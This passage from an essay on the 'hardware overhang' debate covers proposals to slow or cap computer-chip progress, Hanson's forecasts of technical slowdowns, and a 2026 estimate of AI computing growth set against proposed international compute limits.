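Branwen acknowledged that restrictions would also harm ordinary people by keeping computing power expensive, especially for poor countries and makers of cheap devices, and that many businesses had planned on Moore's law continuing. "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills," Branwen wrote. Justifying these harms would take a very strong argument, which Branwen declined to make. Branwen assumed that someone had already made one and considered only whether the policy could work.

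Readers added that better computers help people design drugs, fight epidemics and use less fuel. Branwen replied that cheap computing also helps people develop biological weapons and dangerous nanotechnology, so the overall effect on safety is hard to calculate. Another reader thought slower chips would probably prevent both emulation and AI rather than change which came first, and that only a great optimist would expect researchers to produce safe, designed AI in the meantime. Branwen agreed that expecting this would be optimistic, but denied having suggested it.

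### A slowdown that nobody chooses

Chip progress might also slow without intervention. Branwen cited an economic model in which chip factories become too expensive between 2015 and 2025, after which chips improve more slowly. In *Slowing Computer Gains*, Hanson predicted a series of slowdowns for technical reasons. Programmers were already struggling to write software for many parallel processors, and stacking chips in layers would require further changes. Around 2035, chips would approach the minimum energy physically required to erase information. Engineers could get past this limit with *reversible* computing, which erases very little information, but they would have to run each part of the chip more slowly to save energy.

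Hanson doubted that all this would slow useful gains by more than a factor of four over the next half century. A fourfold slowdown would still greatly reduce an overhang, without any government action. If software arrives twenty years late, a doubling time of eight years instead of two cuts the overhang from a factor of about 1,000 to less than six.

But Hanson expected a milder slowdown for brain emulation, which already divides well among many processors, and doubted that gains for emulation would slow by much more than a factor of two. With a doubling time of four years, a twenty-year delay in emulation software would still create an overhang of a factor of 32. The neural networks behind modern AI also divide well among many processors, so hardware progress may slow less for AI than a forecast for ordinary computing would suggest.

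### Whether anyone wanted faster chips

None of these writers argued between 2008 and 2016 for speeding up the development of computer chips to reduce a hardware overhang. Those who feared an overhang and wanted to speed something up chose AI software, brain scanning or neuroscience. When they discussed chips, they usually considered slowing their development. Bostrom did argue for faster hardware progress on behalf of people alive today, but because it would bring superintelligence sooner, even if the overhang were larger.

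The omission makes sense, because faster chips enlarge the overhang if AI is software-limited and leave it close to 1 if AI is hardware-limited. Someone could have argued that faster progress would bring chips closer to their physical limits before AI arrived, leaving less room for improvement during takeoff. Since the first AI would also have more powerful computers available, this would make takeoff gentler only if designing better chips during takeoff were more dangerous than having many copies of the AI at the start.

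### AI chips in 2026

Growth in AI computing capacity has not slowed as Hanson's forecast for ordinary computers might suggest. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates 2.5-fold yearly growth from the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. At that pace, capacity would grow about a hundredfold in five years, compared with tenfold at the Moore's law rate of doubling every 18 months. The two rates measure different things, because Moore's law describes better and cheaper chips, while sales also grow when companies spend more. Demand from AI companies has also given manufacturers a reason to keep paying for expensive factories.

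Some people now want to limit how much of this computing power AI can use. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on preventing uncontrollable AI, proposes hard limits on the computation that developers may use to train and run neural networks. Security features in the hardware would help inspectors verify compliance. Like Berglas, the essay treats hardware as a core tool because anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it abroad. It also argues that the limits must be international, because developers could avoid a local ban by moving.

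Unlike Berglas's moratorium, this would let factories keep improving chips and people keep using them for other things, so governments might find it easier to accept. But a large overhang could build up. If AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year while the limits stayed fixed for five years, developers could use almost a hundred times as much computing power once the limits ended or someone found a way around them. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because companies would have less reason to buy AI chips that they could not use for their largest models.
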